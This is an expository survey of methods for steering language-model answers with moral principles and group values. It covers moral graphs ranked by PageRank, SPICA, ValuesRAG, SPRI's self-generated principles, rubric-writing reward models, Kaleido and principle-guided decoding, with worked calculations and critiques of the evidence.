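1. A model reads the conversation and describes its moral context in a few words, such as "when advising someone in distress".
2. A program matches this description to the contexts recorded on the links and collects the cards they connect.
3. The program ranks those cards by their links.
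4. The text of the winning card goes into the prompt. The model works out which items on the card apply and writes its answer.

The ranking uses PageRank, an algorithm designed for web pages. Each link supports the card it points to, and support counts for more when it comes from a card that is itself well supported. In a simple form, the score of card *v* is

*s*(*v*) = 1 + 0.85 Σ *s*(*u*)/out(*u*)

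where the sum runs over every card *u* with a link to *v*, and out(*u*) is the number of links leaving *u*. The factor 0.85 is PageRank's customary setting.

Suppose a user writes, "My father has dementia and keeps asking when my mother is coming home. She died two years ago. What do I tell him?" The model describes the context as "when caring for a confused relative", and the graph has four cards for that context.

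| Invented card | What to attend to | Wiser card it links to | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truth | whether he has the facts right | Gentle honesty | 1.00 |
| Keeping the peace | ways to end his distress quickly | Gentle honesty | 1.00 |
| Gentle honesty | words that calm him without deceiving him | Answering the feeling | 2.70 |
| Answering the feeling | the longing behind his question, and memories to share | none | 3.30 |

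No links lead to the first two cards, so each scores 1. "Gentle honesty" scores 1 + 0.85 × (1 + 1) = 2.70, and "Answering the feeling" scores 1 + 0.85 × 2.70 = 3.30. "Answering the feeling" has only one incoming link, while "Gentle honesty" has two, but it scores higher because 85% of the score for "Gentle honesty" is added to its own. With the winning card's text in the prompt, the model might suggest that the user ask the father what he misses about his wife, instead of telling him again that she has died.

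This inheritance assumes that people who judge the second card wiser than the first, and the third wiser than the second, would also judge the third wiser than the first. Klingefjord and colleagues found some support for one such step and called for more research on the rest.

Suppose participants also judge that moving from "Answering the feeling" back to "Plain truth" is a gain in wisdom, perhaps because they find the comforting answer evasive. The links now form a cycle of three cards. "Gentle honesty" now scores highest at 8.87, followed by "Answering the feeling" at 8.54 and "Plain truth" at 8.26. Ignoring the three links in the cycle, as the researchers did in their trial, also puts "Gentle honesty" first, because the only remaining link leads to it from "Keeping the peace". PageRank produces a winner even when there is a cycle, so a builder should check for cycles before trusting the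 scores. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest settling such conflicts by a vote or with separate models for people who disagree.

Some stages of this method have been tested much more than others. The interviews, the merging of cards and the judgments on stories were all part of a study with 500 people. The paper demonstrates the steps from request to answer in only one conversation, in which one of the researchers asks a prompted GPT-4 about a child who doesn't want to take prescribed Ritalin. It compares this with a similar conversation in which Claude 2.1 picks principles from a constitution written with public input. Claude's replies are more generic, but the conversations use different models and different principles, so the comparison can't isolate the graph's effect.

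Klingefjord and colleagues also proposed two ways to train a model on the graph. Human or AI raters could score answers by how well they follow the top card for the context, or a reward model, which scores answers during training, could learn directly from the graph's links. In 2024 they were fine-tuning a model on a larger graph and did not yet know whether users would prefer that model.

### When no context fits, or two do

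A program that looks for the nearest recorded context will always find one, even if the request is about a tax return and the graph covers abortion, parenting and a riot. A builder therefore needs to set a minimum similarity, below which the system uses a general instruction instead.

It could also search the cards directly, since a card may be useful outside the context it came from. Klingefjord and colleagues tested this by showing participants a mix of cards from their own question and the other two, and asking which would be wise to apply. Participants chose 38.2 percent of the cards from their own question and 38.3 percent of the others. However, the program had already selected cards close to each participant's own value, so the result doesn't show that any card would transfer equally well.

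A request can also fit two contexts at once. A nurse who asks how to tell a frightened patient about a medication error is both admitting a mistake and dealing with someone in distress. The program can't choose between the two contexts' winning cards by comparing their scores, because a score depends on how many cards and links its context has. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that contexts change during a conversation, so the program can choose again at every message. This helps when one context follows another, but not when both apply at the same time, as they do for the nurse.

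Inserting both winning cards is the simplest solution, but it may not work well. According to *PICACO*, a 2026 paper on putting values into prompts, models struggle to reconcile several values in a single prompt, especially conflicting ones such as stimulation and tradition. The graph may already contain a card that balances the two concerns. If it doesn't, and the combination comes up often, the builder can treat the combination as a separate context and collect judgments for it.

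A similar problem arises within one context when no chain of links connects the top two cards. For example, participants saw neither igniting curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment as the wiser value, but PageRank still ranks the one with more support first. In such cases, the program should pass both cards to the model or ask the user which concern matters more.

### Retrieving the norms of a group

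A moral graph is meant to produce one ranking that everyone can accept. Klingefjord and colleagues don't know how well the process would work in countries such as Nigeria or China. Other researchers keep each group's norms separate and retrieve those of the user's group.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Spica*, store scenarios instead of written principles. A scenario consists of a request, several possible responses, and ratings from individual members of each group. An ordinary retriever would pick the scenarios most similar to the new request. SPICA adds two measures of whether a scenario reveals a norm that the group really holds:

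stability = −(variance of the members' ratings of a response, averaged over responses)

contrast = variance of a member's ratings across the responses, averaged over members

Suppose two members each rate two responses from 1 to 5. If both give the first response 5 and the second 1, stability is 0, the highest possible value, and contrast is 4. If the second member reverses the ratings, contrast remains 4 but stability falls to −4 because the members disagree. If both members rate both responses 3, stability and contrast are both 0 because the members agree but prefer neither response. SPICA adds these measures to the similarity score and fits the weights so that the ratings in a retrieved scenario predict the group's ratings for the new request.

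Chen and colleagues tested this on Democrats and Republicans, dividing each party into people who regularly take part in religious activities and people who don't. They collected ratings from 544 people and had 120 others rate the final answers. In the most successful version, GPT-4o's prompt included both a response the group liked and one it disliked. The table gives the change in average rating, on a five-point scale, compared with GPT-4o's answers without examples.

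| Group | Retrieval by similarity | SPICA |
|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Non-religious Democrats | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Religious Republicans | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Non-religious Republicans | −0.11 | +0.05 |

Similarity search made the answers worse for both Republican groups, even though the examples carried their own group's ratings. SPICA improved the answers for all four groups, though it helped non-religious Democrats less than similarity search did. But the effects were tiny, and no method was significantly better than another over all the groups together. SPICA's gain of 0.16 over similarity search for non-religious Republicans was barely significant (*p* = 0.044), which is weak evidence when there are four groups to test. Each scenario was guaranteed only two ratings per group, so stability may often have been the variance of just two numbers. SPICA made almost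 no difference on Llama 3 8B, a small open model.

When Chen and colleagues merged the four groups into one, the new measures added little and similarity search was good enough. The extra ratings are probably worth collecting only where groups disagree.

*ValuesRAG* (Seo, Yuan and Bu, 2025) infers how a person would answer a question from the values of people with similar demographics. A model summarized the answers of 97,221 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire about beliefs and norms, writing one paragraph on each person's values and another on their demographics. For a new person, an embedding search finds the 100 respondents with the most similar demographics. A second model reorders them, and the value summaries of the top three go into the prompt used to infer the new person's answer.

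This search doesn't use the question. A 63-year-old Protestant man gets the same three summaries whether he asks about premarital sex or taxes. In the notation used earlier, *K* depends on the person asking and hardly at all on the question.

Seo and colleagues tested ValuesRAG on surveys from Europe, the United States, China, India, Latin America and Africa, reducing each answer to agreement or disagreement. With GPT-4o mini, average accuracy was 49.7 percent when the model received no information about the person, 57.6 percent when it received their demographics and 62.0 percent with ValuesRAG. The gain over demographics alone was largest in India (61.6 to 70.0 percent) and smallest in the United States (75.6 to 77.8 percent). Giving the model five random example questions with answers, a method based on *Self-Alignment* (2024), yielded only 51.2 percent. ValuesRAG's accuracy fell to 60.7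 percent when it retrieved ten people instead of three.

In a further experiment, Seo and colleagues gave the model a one-paragraph summary of the values of the person whose answers it had to predict, drawn from that person's replies to other questions in the World Values Survey. Accuracy was 68.9 percent, compared with 67.5 percent when the model had only demographics, which suggests that a summary of values may add little. Either the summary loses most of what matters, or people's other answers are a poor guide to the next one. Even a perfect prediction of a survey answer wouldn't settle how an assistant should reply, such as whether it should bring up a user's disapproval of divorce when that user asks for a divorce lawyer.

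### Whether a group's norm fits its members

The main objection to this kind of retrieval is that a group's average may describe few of its members, partly because some information is lost when researchers build the group's profile. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) averages survey answers into a score for each value, so a group split between two extremes can look moderate. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) describes training data that treat a group's most common answer as its stance. If 40 percent of a group choose one answer and 30 percent choose each of two others, the model learns a stance that most members did not choose. The data also leave out questions on which all the groups share a most common answer, so the model learns how groups differ but little about what they have in common.

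More is lost when a model applies the profile. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the age, education, occupation and other demographic details of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents and asked the models 55 questions about values. They counted how often a model's answers were closer to the middle of the person's group than the person's own answers were. The answers of another randomly chosen group member are closer about half the time. GPT-5.1's answers were closer 80.8 percent of the time, and those of Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, were closer 83.2 percent of the time.

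This is partly sensible guessing, because when a model is given only someone's age, job and continent, the answer with the smallest expected error lies near the middle of the group. The profiles made five of the seven models more accurate. For GPT-5.1, the correlation between its answers and the person's rose from 0.584 to 0.613. But stereotyping doesn't always improve accuracy. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate with profiles while still placing 69.4 percent of people closer to the middle than they were. The harm comes mainly when an assistant treats such a guess as knowledge about the user.

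Seo and colleagues argue that retrieving several real people avoids stereotypes, because people with similar demographics can hold different values. In their premarital sex example, one retrieved man holds progressive views and another is a political moderate. This is better than using a single average, but demographics still determine who gets retrieved, and Seo and colleagues warn that this may reinforce boundaries between groups. Adding detail about values can also make the problem worse. When Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 statements of values derived from the survey along with the demographic profile, the share of people placed too close to the middle rose from 81.4 to 93.3 percent. They tested only one model, and the statements were bound to correlate with demographics, but ValuesRAG adds similar material.

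Another reply is to learn about users from conversation. Zhong and colleagues replaced the profile with a conversation about careers or investments in which the same details came up naturally. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 80.8 to 32.4 percent, well below the human baseline. But its answers also became less accurate, with correlations of 0.539 after the career conversations and 0.574 after the investment ones, both lower than the 0.584 it achieved with no information about the person. The conversations moved GPT-5.1 away from the group without bringing it closer to the individual. Qwen2.5-72B was more accurate than with no information, but it kept most of its pull towards the middle.

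SPICA can still select a scenario that divides a group if the scenario is similar enough to the request. A more cautious builder could use SPICA's stability measure to set a minimum level of agreement among members, and apply no group norm below it. Chen and colleagues warn that tools built around each group's values could become echo chambers. They also say that choosing to group people by politics and religion doesn't mean they endorse dividing people that way.

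Systems can also work from the individual's own values. *ValueSim* (2025) turns a person's survey answers into a backstory. On 100 simulated users, this predicted further answers better than supplying all 232 earlier answers or retrieving the three most relevant. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a profile with a target for each of several values, such as care, fairness and authority. A model scores the candidate answers on the same values, and the system picks the one whose scores are closest to the profile. Two members of the same group can then get different answers, but only if the system has information about each person's values, which a hospital's chatbot would have to ask a new patient for.

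## Writing new principles for each request

A principle library covers only the situations that its builders foresaw or that their collected requests happened to include. A model can instead write principles when the request arrives. SPRI is the most fully worked-out system of this kind. In it, Zhan and colleagues pair a base model, which drafts principles and answers, with a critic, a second model that scores the drafts. It works in five steps:

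1. The base model reads the request and drafts principles. Its prompt may include seed examples, each of which shows a request with a suitable principle.
2. The critic comments on the draft and scores it from 1 to 5 for how useful it would be in guiding a response.
3. If the score is below 4, the base model revises the principles using the comments, and the critic looks again. This loop stops at a score of 4 or after four rounds.
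4. The base model answers the request with the final principles in its prompt.
5. The critic scores the answer by how well it follows those principles, and the base model revises it under the same limits.

Each loop takes one call to write the first draft, then up to four rounds, each with one call to score the draft and one to revise it. Across the two loops, a request that fails every round takes 2 × (1 + 4 × 2) = 18 calls, and one that passes immediately takes four. The fourth revision is not scored, so the most difficult requests can end up with principles that the critic never accepted.

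This seldom happened. In the main test, SPRI averaged between 4.3 and 6.0 calls per reply, depending on the base model. A revision usually costs two extra calls, so an average of 4.5 means about one revision for every four replies. Either the first drafts were good or the critic was lenient. The ablation tests changed only the seed examples, so they don't show how much the critic contributes.

### Emotional support for 30 Reddit posts

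The main test covered cognitive reappraisal, in which a counsellor helps someone see a distressing situation in a less distressing way. Clinical psychologists had already written detailed principles for it, which served as the oracle principles. The test used 30 Reddit posts from people seeking support. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 10 for alignment with the psychologists' principles and from 1 to 5 for empathy.

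Four models replied to the posts with a plain prompt, with repeated requests to improve the reply, with SPRI, and with the psychologists' principles. Each cell gives alignment, then empathy.

| Model | Plain prompt | Repeated revision | SPRI | Expert principles | SPRI's share of the expert gain in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.90 / 4.50 | 7.73 / 4.53 | 8.00 / 4.73 | 8.67 / 4.80 | 13% |
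| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.77 / 4.43 | 7.50 / 4.27 | 8.17 / 4.77 | 8.53 / 4.20 | 53% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.10 / 3.90 | 7.20 / 4.07 | 7.90 / 4.47 | 8.33 / 4.30 | 65% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7.53 / 4.50 | 6.60 / 3.90 | 8.03 / 4.77 | 8.17 / 4.07 | 78% |

The last column is SPRI's gain over the plain prompt divided by the gain from expert principles. For Llama-3-8B, this is (7.90 − 7.10) / (8.33 − 7.10), or 65 percent.

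Zhan and colleagues say SPRI performs on a par with expert principles. That is reasonable for Mixtral, where SPRI fell only 0.14 short. But with GPT-4o-mini, SPRI beat the plain prompt by 0.10, which is three points over thirty replies and not statistically significant. The expert baseline in the table also favours SPRI. It applies the psychologists' principles over six calls, and a single-call version scored higher on alignment with every model. Against that version, SPRI's shares drop to 10, 39, 58 and 48 percent.

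More model calls alone don't explain SPRI's gains, since repeated revision took six calls per reply and lowered alignment in three of the four models. The principles themselves must have contributed, but the base model had some help writing them.

### What the seed example contributed

SPRI's prompt for this test contained one seed example, taken from the psychologists' own principles. The researchers then ran SPRI without that example, and again with six seed examples on unrelated subjects, such as how to greet a client from Saudi Arabia. The table shows alignment.

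| Model | Plain prompt | SPRI, no seed | SPRI, unrelated seeds | SPRI, expert seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.90 | 7.67 | 7.67 | 8.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.77 | 7.77 | 7.87 | 8.17 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.10 | 7.73 | 7.70 | 7.90 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7.53 | 7.60 | 7.57 | 8.03 |

Without the seed, GPT-4o-mini did significantly worse than with a plain prompt, Llama-3.1-70B did no better, and Mixtral gained only 0.07. Only Llama-3-8B kept most of its improvement. Using an unrelated seed helped about as little as using none, so the models needed the expert's content and not just an example of what a principle looks like.

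Without the expert seed, alignment fell by about 4 percent on average. Zhan and colleagues conclude from this that SPRI is robust to the choice of seed, but its lead over the plain prompt was only 6.1 percent, so the expert seed accounts for most of that lead. The alignment measure also favours the expert seed, because it scores agreement with the set of principles the seed came from.

The empathy ratings are better evidence for SPRI. It raised empathy in all four models, by 0.23 to 0.57 points, and most of this gain remained without the seed (0.17 to 0.40 points). In three models, SPRI's replies scored higher for empathy than replies written with the psychologists' principles. But the ratings come from one model judge and 30 posts, and the unseeded gain over the plain prompt was statistically significant only for the two Llama models. These results suggest that models can write principles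 that make a reply more empathetic, but need an expert's example to write the principles a psychologist would.

### Scoring rubrics and training data

SPRI can also write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an answer. Zhan and colleagues tested this on 695 tasks from BiGGen Bench, where people had written a separate rubric for each task, using 2,780 responses with human ratings. They gave SPRI three human-written rubrics as seed examples for each type of task. They withheld the reference answers because the model judges tended to rely on them instead of the rubric.

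The measure was the correlation between a model judge's scores and the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. For GPT-4o-mini, the correlation was 0.377 with a plain question about quality, 0.416 with one general rubric for all tasks, 0.472 with SPRI's rubrics and 0.550 with human-written rubrics. SPRI's rubrics achieved about 55 percent of the human-written rubrics' gain over the plain question with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, and 29 percent with Prometheus-2, an open model built for judging. With Mixtral, SPRI's rubrics did worse than the plain question.

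Seeds were important here too. Without them, the correlation fell to 0.410 for both GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, slightly lower than with one general rubric for every task. The effect was especially large on safety tasks, where GPT-4o-mini's correlation was 0.175 without seeds, 0.385 with them and 0.664 with human rubrics.

In the third test, Llama-3-70B used SPRI to write answers to about 60,000 requests from two public datasets, and the researchers trained six smaller models on these answers. They then tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, training on SPRI's data produced the highest score, 0.7 to 3.8 points above the next best method.

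This is SPRI's most consistent result, although much of the benefit came from the larger model. Three of the six models had not yet been trained as assistants, and training on SPRI's data raised their scores by about 11 points on average. Training on Llama-3-70B's ordinary answers, written without any principles, produced about two thirds of that gain. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was already an assistant, scored 66.1 percent before the extra training and 56.4 or 58.0 percent after it, depending on the dataset. The alternatives to SPRI's data lowered its score even more.

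The researchers had expected SPRI to do well on TruthfulQA because it often writes principles that ask for both sides of a question. Such principles discourage overconfident answers, but they may also lead a model to invent a second side. For instance, one of the researchers' examples asks whether your body becomes weaker if you don't exercise, and muscles do weaken without exercise.

### Generated and retrieved guidelines compared

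Luo and colleagues had Vicuna answer each of the 103 questions in their test of general quality twice, once with guidelines retrieved from the Guide-Align library and once with guidelines that GPT-3.5 wrote for that question. GPT-4 again judged each pair of answers twice. The answers with retrieved guidelines won 93 comparisons, lost 92 and tied 21. They did better on questions about helpfulness and honesty, while those with generated guidelines did better on harmlessness and miscellaneous questions. The generated guidelines were no better overall, despite taking 26 times as long.

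GPT-3.5 wrote both the library and the new guidelines, so the test measures the effect of tailoring guidelines to the request. Guidelines written for a similar question worked as well as those written for the question being answered. A modest difference could still exist, because with 185 decisive comparisons the margin of error on the win rate is at least seven percentage points in either direction.

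Retrieval did this well because the library was large and varied. In the *NORMCRAFT* tests, where the library lacked many of the relevant norms, generated norms did far better than retrieved ones. The choice between retrieval and generation depends largely on how often requests need norms that the library lacks.

A system can also retrieve examples and have the model write new principles based on them. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) tried this on health questions for which physicians had written rubrics. For each new question, a retriever found the 20 most similar questions, and Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, read the physicians' rubrics for them and then wrote a new one. A judge scored answers with the new rubric. The rank correlation between these scores and those from the physicians' own rubric was 0.43 with no examples, 0.47 with random examples and 0.50 with retrieved ones. It rose to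 0.55 when Qwen3-14B wrote its rubric without reasoning first.

This fits SPRI's ablation, in which the model also wrote better criteria after seeing an expert's work on a similar problem. SPRI uses the same seeds for every request in a task, so retrieving seeds for each request would be a simple improvement. However, the retrieved examples also led Qwen3-14B to write more criteria that repeated one another.

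### Principles in reward models

Much of the recent work on generated principles concerns reward models. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one developed at the Chinese company DeepSeek. It receives a request and one or more candidate answers, writes principles for judging them, criticises each answer and gives it a score from 1 to 10. Unlike SPRI, it receives the answers before it writes the principles, so the principles can focus on how the answers differ.

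On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o chose the better answer 76.1 percent of the time without principles and 75.9 percent of the time with principles it wrote itself. Keeping only the principles that had led to the correct choice raised the figure to 77.8 percent. This filter shows what good principles could achieve, but it can't be used on a new request because it requires the correct choice in advance. Gemma-2-27B, a weaker model, improved from 59.1 to 64.0 percent with its own principles on the same set, but fell from 56.1 to 55.8 percent on a set about following instructions.

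Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-27B to write better principles, using a method they call self-principled critique tuning. The model first learned from sample judgments that reached the correct verdict. Then, during reinforcement learning, it wrote principles, critiques and scores, and received a reward of +1 if its scores identified the best answer and −1 if they didn't. The trained model averaged 69.9 percent over four sets of results, compared with 67.5 percent for a version that didn't write principles.

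Running the model several times gives several sets of principles, and the system adds up the scores. If *S*ᵢⱼ is the score of answer *i* in run *j*, the final score is

*S*ᵢ = Σⱼ *S*ᵢⱼ

Suppose answer A scores 7, 8 and 5 in three runs, and answer B scores 6, 7 and 9. A scores higher in two of the runs, but B has the higher total, 22 to 20, because one set of principles revealed a large difference between them. With 32 runs, accuracy rose to 71.0 percent, and to 72.8 percent when another trained model discarded the least reliable judgments.

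Later systems differ mainly in where the criteria come from. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one that turns each instruction into a checklist, another that derives rubrics from expert answers, and a third that compares preferred and rejected answers to see what separates them. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses human preferences to train a model that writes rubrics. Its rubrics were more useful for training a research agent than a fixed general rubric or rubrics written by GPT-5.

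But a generator can get better at telling answers apart while its criteria move away from what experts would write. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) compared a generator's criteria with experts' criteria before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded the generator for separating better answers from worse ones. Agreement with the experts fell on every measure after training. Benchmarks such as DeepSeek's measure whether a model picks the right answer, so they can't detect this change.

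### How generated criteria fall short

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between generated and human-written criteria on newer models. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers and had experts write a rubric for each request without seeing the answers. Model judges then chose the better answer in each pair with no rubric, with one they had written and with the expert's.

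| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Own rubric's share of the human gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 41% |

The researchers deliberately chose difficult pairs. In many, the worse answer was longer or better formatted. They chose others because model judges had reasoned badly about them. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests. But the judges could apply good criteria when they had them, so most of their errors came from writing the wrong criteria.

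In one case, a user asks what 120,000 will yield in savings over 30 years and gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the missing rate, while the generated rubric checks the arithmetic. Using its own rubric, the judge rejected an answer that asked for the rate and accepted one that assumed 3 percent. The accuracy gap between generated and human rubrics was largest on safety requests. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly on 25 percent of them with its own rubrics, worse than guessing, and on 91 percent with human rubrics, which spelled out when to refuse.

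Using more computation didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 46.7 to 45.7 percent as it refined its rubrics further, and from 48.0 to 46.8 percent when it wrote 32 rubrics instead of four. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4 percent with just two human-written criteria. These results are a reason to doubt that more rounds with a critic would improve SPRI's principles much.

Expert guidance can close part of the gap. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) describes a rubric generator for financial research that uses such guidance. On one benchmark, it recovered 60.8 percent of the experts' criteria along with their expected values, compared with 32.5 percent for the best unguided method. When the comparison ignored expected values, unguided methods did much better, and some scored higher than the guided generator. A model can often guess that an answer should discuss a company's debt, for example,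 without knowing which figure to check for.

### Listing the values at stake

An earlier system, Kaleido, lists what matters in a situation without recommending what to do. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 list relevant values, rights and duties for 31,000 situations that people had typed into an online demonstration of a moral-judgment model. This produced 218,000 entries. In a check of a tenth of them, all three annotators approved 91 percent. The researchers then trained Kaleido on the entries.

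For each situation, Kaleido generates 100 candidate values, discards those with low relevance scores and removes near duplicates. It also labels each remaining value as supporting the action, opposing it or depending on the context. For a lie that protects a friend's feelings, honesty opposes the action and the friend's well-being supports it. Small changes in the situation alter the list. When Leticia kisses Marco, health is normally irrelevant, but it counts against the kiss if Marco is sick.

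Human raters preferred lists from the largest version of Kaleido to GPT-4's in 58.3 percent of comparisons. The relevance filter contributed to this, since removing the filter from a smaller version lowered that version's rate from 55.5 to 51.9 percent. But the filter's scores correlated only weakly (0.25 to 0.31) with the share of people who considered a value relevant. Kaleido had learned to predict whether GPT-4 would list a value, not whether people would care about it in that situation.

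The labels can also produce a verdict:

*V* = Σ *R*(*v*) × *d*(*v*)

where *R*(*v*) is the relevance of value *v*, and *d*(*v*) is positive if the value supports the action and negative if it opposes it. With invented scores of 0.9 for honesty and 0.8 for the friend's well-being, and *d* at −1 and +1, the total for the lie is −0.1. Anyone can see which values decided the result and set a value's weight to zero if they reject it. The researchers found that uncertain verdicts were more common in ambiguous or controversial situations, so an assistant could use them as a sign that it should present both views.

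Value Kaleidoscope also tests Kaleido for the false balance that SPRI's principles risk, using ten clearly bad and ten clearly good situations. Kaleido produced no values in favour of the bad ones or against the good ones. Twenty extreme examples are limited evidence, since a model is more likely to invent a second side when a question sounds open.

To examine whose values such a list contains, Sorensen and colleagues asked 613 people of varied backgrounds whether they agreed with the entries and found no significant differences between groups. All the respondents lived in the United States, and the researchers warn that GPT-4 may still have favoured the values of majorities.

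### When nobody has approved the principle

If a stored principle leads to a bad answer, an operator can find out who wrote and approved it, but a principle written for the current request has no such history. SPRI's critic can't replace an approver, because it scores principles by how useful they are for guiding a response, and a clear, relevant principle can still be one the operator would never accept.

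Unreviewed criteria can also contain mistakes that a person would spot immediately. In an example from Dhole, a user in labour at a small rural health post asks what to do if complications arise. Criteria should add points for good behaviour and subtract them for bad, but five of the ten criteria that Qwen3-14B wrote without examples have the wrong sign. One takes four points from an answer for not downplaying the urgency. Such errors may have been common, as answers averaged slightly below zero under rubrics written this way and 0.37 under the physicians' rubrics. With retrieved examples, only one of twelve criteria has the wrong sign, but it takes off ten points for avoiding unsafe interventions.

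Values also enter through the seeds. The six that SPRI used for its training data include one on whether a state should allow abortion when a prenatal condition is fatal. It includes an instruction to describe the risks women face in getting abortion care, even where exceptions should apply. Some people would consider this information essential, while others would call it one-sided. The seed was in the prompt when the model wrote principles for tens of thousands of training answers.

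Users can also influence the principles, because the base model writes them from the request. A user who wants a harmful answer can try to word the request so that the model writes permissive principles. Libraries have a similar weakness, and Luo and colleagues warn that someone could fill one with malicious guidelines. But an operator can inspect a library before using it, while a generator has to resist manipulation in every new request.

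Training a generator on human preferences gives its principles only indirect human approval, because a preference between two answers reveals only values on which they differ. In *Beyond Preferences*, one person wrote that they wanted AI not to give vile or unethical responses. Comparing answers from a model that already avoids such responses would rarely reveal this principle. The paper therefore also asks people why they preferred an answer and derives principles from their reasons.

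Principles generated for each request are less accountable than a reviewed library, but may be more accountable than a vague constitution. Nobody approves a generated principle or a model's interpretation of a general one such as "avoid harm". However, SPRI writes its interpretation down, so a reviewer can read it and object. A critique step with a fixed constitution, as in *Reflect*, lets people inspect the standard in advance but still leaves its application to the model.

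Liu and colleagues acknowledge that generated principles can amplify biases in the training data, and they want people to remain involved. Reviewers can read samples of the log, but this finds rare problems slowly. If one principle in a thousand is unacceptable, they must read about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

It is usually better to generate principles in advance and have people review them before use. Guide-Align's comparison suggests that this does little harm to quality when the library of reviewed principles covers the request. The model needs to write new principles only for requests that match nothing in the library. For these, the system can give the model the closest approved principles as a starting point and record what it writes, so that reviewers can add the good ones to the library. If the stakes are high, as they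 are for a woman in labour, the system should instead use a cautious instruction that someone has already approved.

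## Putting the principles into the prompt, the decoding or the critique

Once a system has selected or written its principles, it can apply them in the prompt, in decoding (when the model chooses each word) or in a critique of the finished draft. A request from *Reflect* illustrates all three. A user asks where to buy a gun to protect a family, and the system has four principles: present different cultural perspectives evenly, answer as an AI and not a human expert, ask a clarifying question if the answer depends on missing context, and be concise.

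### In the prompt

The simplest method is to list the principles above the request and instruct the model to follow them all. With the four principles in its prompt, the model generated an answer explaining that gun availability depends on the user's location. The answer listed licensed dealers, sporting goods stores and gun shows as options in the United States, and included advice to check local rules on permits and background checks. It is short and practical, but doesn't include a question about where the user lives.

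The wording of an instruction can affect whether a model follows it. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compared equivalent phrasings of instructions that require an exact count. One phrasing with "avoid" lowered compliance by 20.5 percentage points compared with a positive instruction, but another hardly lowered it at all. Positive instructions also did worse when they were longer (by 6.7 points) or named their target later (by 18.2 points). Because length and position matter as well as the word "avoid", a builder should state early and briefly what the answer must do. "Ask which country the user lives in" is probably safer than a long sentence about avoiding advice that may not apply everywhere.

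Evidence is mixed on whether the order of constraints in a prompt affects compliance. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models were more likely to follow constraints near the start of a list, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models were more likely to follow those near the end. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) shuffled lists of two to twelve constraints and found that position explained less than 0.1 percent of the variation in compliance. Opposite effects in different models may have cancelled out, or order may matter mainly in longer lists. Most models in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* also complied less when a prompt contained more than 15 constraints, which is one reason to select only a few.

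Principles can go in the system prompt or the user's message. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tried both with the same 160 rules. Moving the rules to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku, lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Builders therefore have to test placement on each model they use.

### In the choice of words

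A model writes by giving every possible next token (roughly, a word) a probability and then picking one. A principle in the prompt changes these probabilities, but sometimes not enough to change the choice. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed amplifying the change. Its method, OPAD, runs the model twice for each token, once with the principle in the prompt and once without it.

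Let π(*w* | *x*, *c*) be the probability of word *w* when the prompt contains request *x* and principle *c*, and π(*w* | *x*) its probability without the principle. Both also depend on the answer so far. OPAD gives each word a reward *r* and a new probability *p*:

*r*(*w*) = ln [π(*w* | *x*, *c*) / π(*w* | *x*)]

*p*(*w*) = π(*w* | *x*, *c*) × exp(*r*(*w*)/β) / *Z*

*Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward is positive for words that the principle makes more likely, and a smaller β gives the reward more weight. The formula gives the probabilities that maximize the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the prompted model's own probabilities, and β sets the strength of that penalty.

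Suppose the prompt includes the principle about clarifying questions, and the answer about guns can begin with "You" (as in "You can buy one from...") or "Which" (as in "Which country are you in?"). The first two columns of percentages are invented.

| First word | Without the principle | With the principle | OPAD, β = 1 | OPAD, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You" | 90% | 60% | 20% | 38% |
| "Which" | 10% | 40% | 80% | 62% |

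With β = 1, "Which" gets 0.4 × 0.4/0.1 = 1.6 and "You" gets 0.6 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.4. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. A model that always picks the most likely word would still begin with "You" if the principle were only in the prompt, but OPAD makes it begin with "Which".

The published reward also includes the same logarithm for the previous word. In the formula, this term is the same for every candidate, so it cancels out when the program divides by *Z*. But including it raised OPAD's win rate over ordinary prompting from 30.3 to 35.8 percent with Vicuna-7B, so the program probably differs slightly from the formula. For example, it may add the previous step's rewards for the whole vocabulary.

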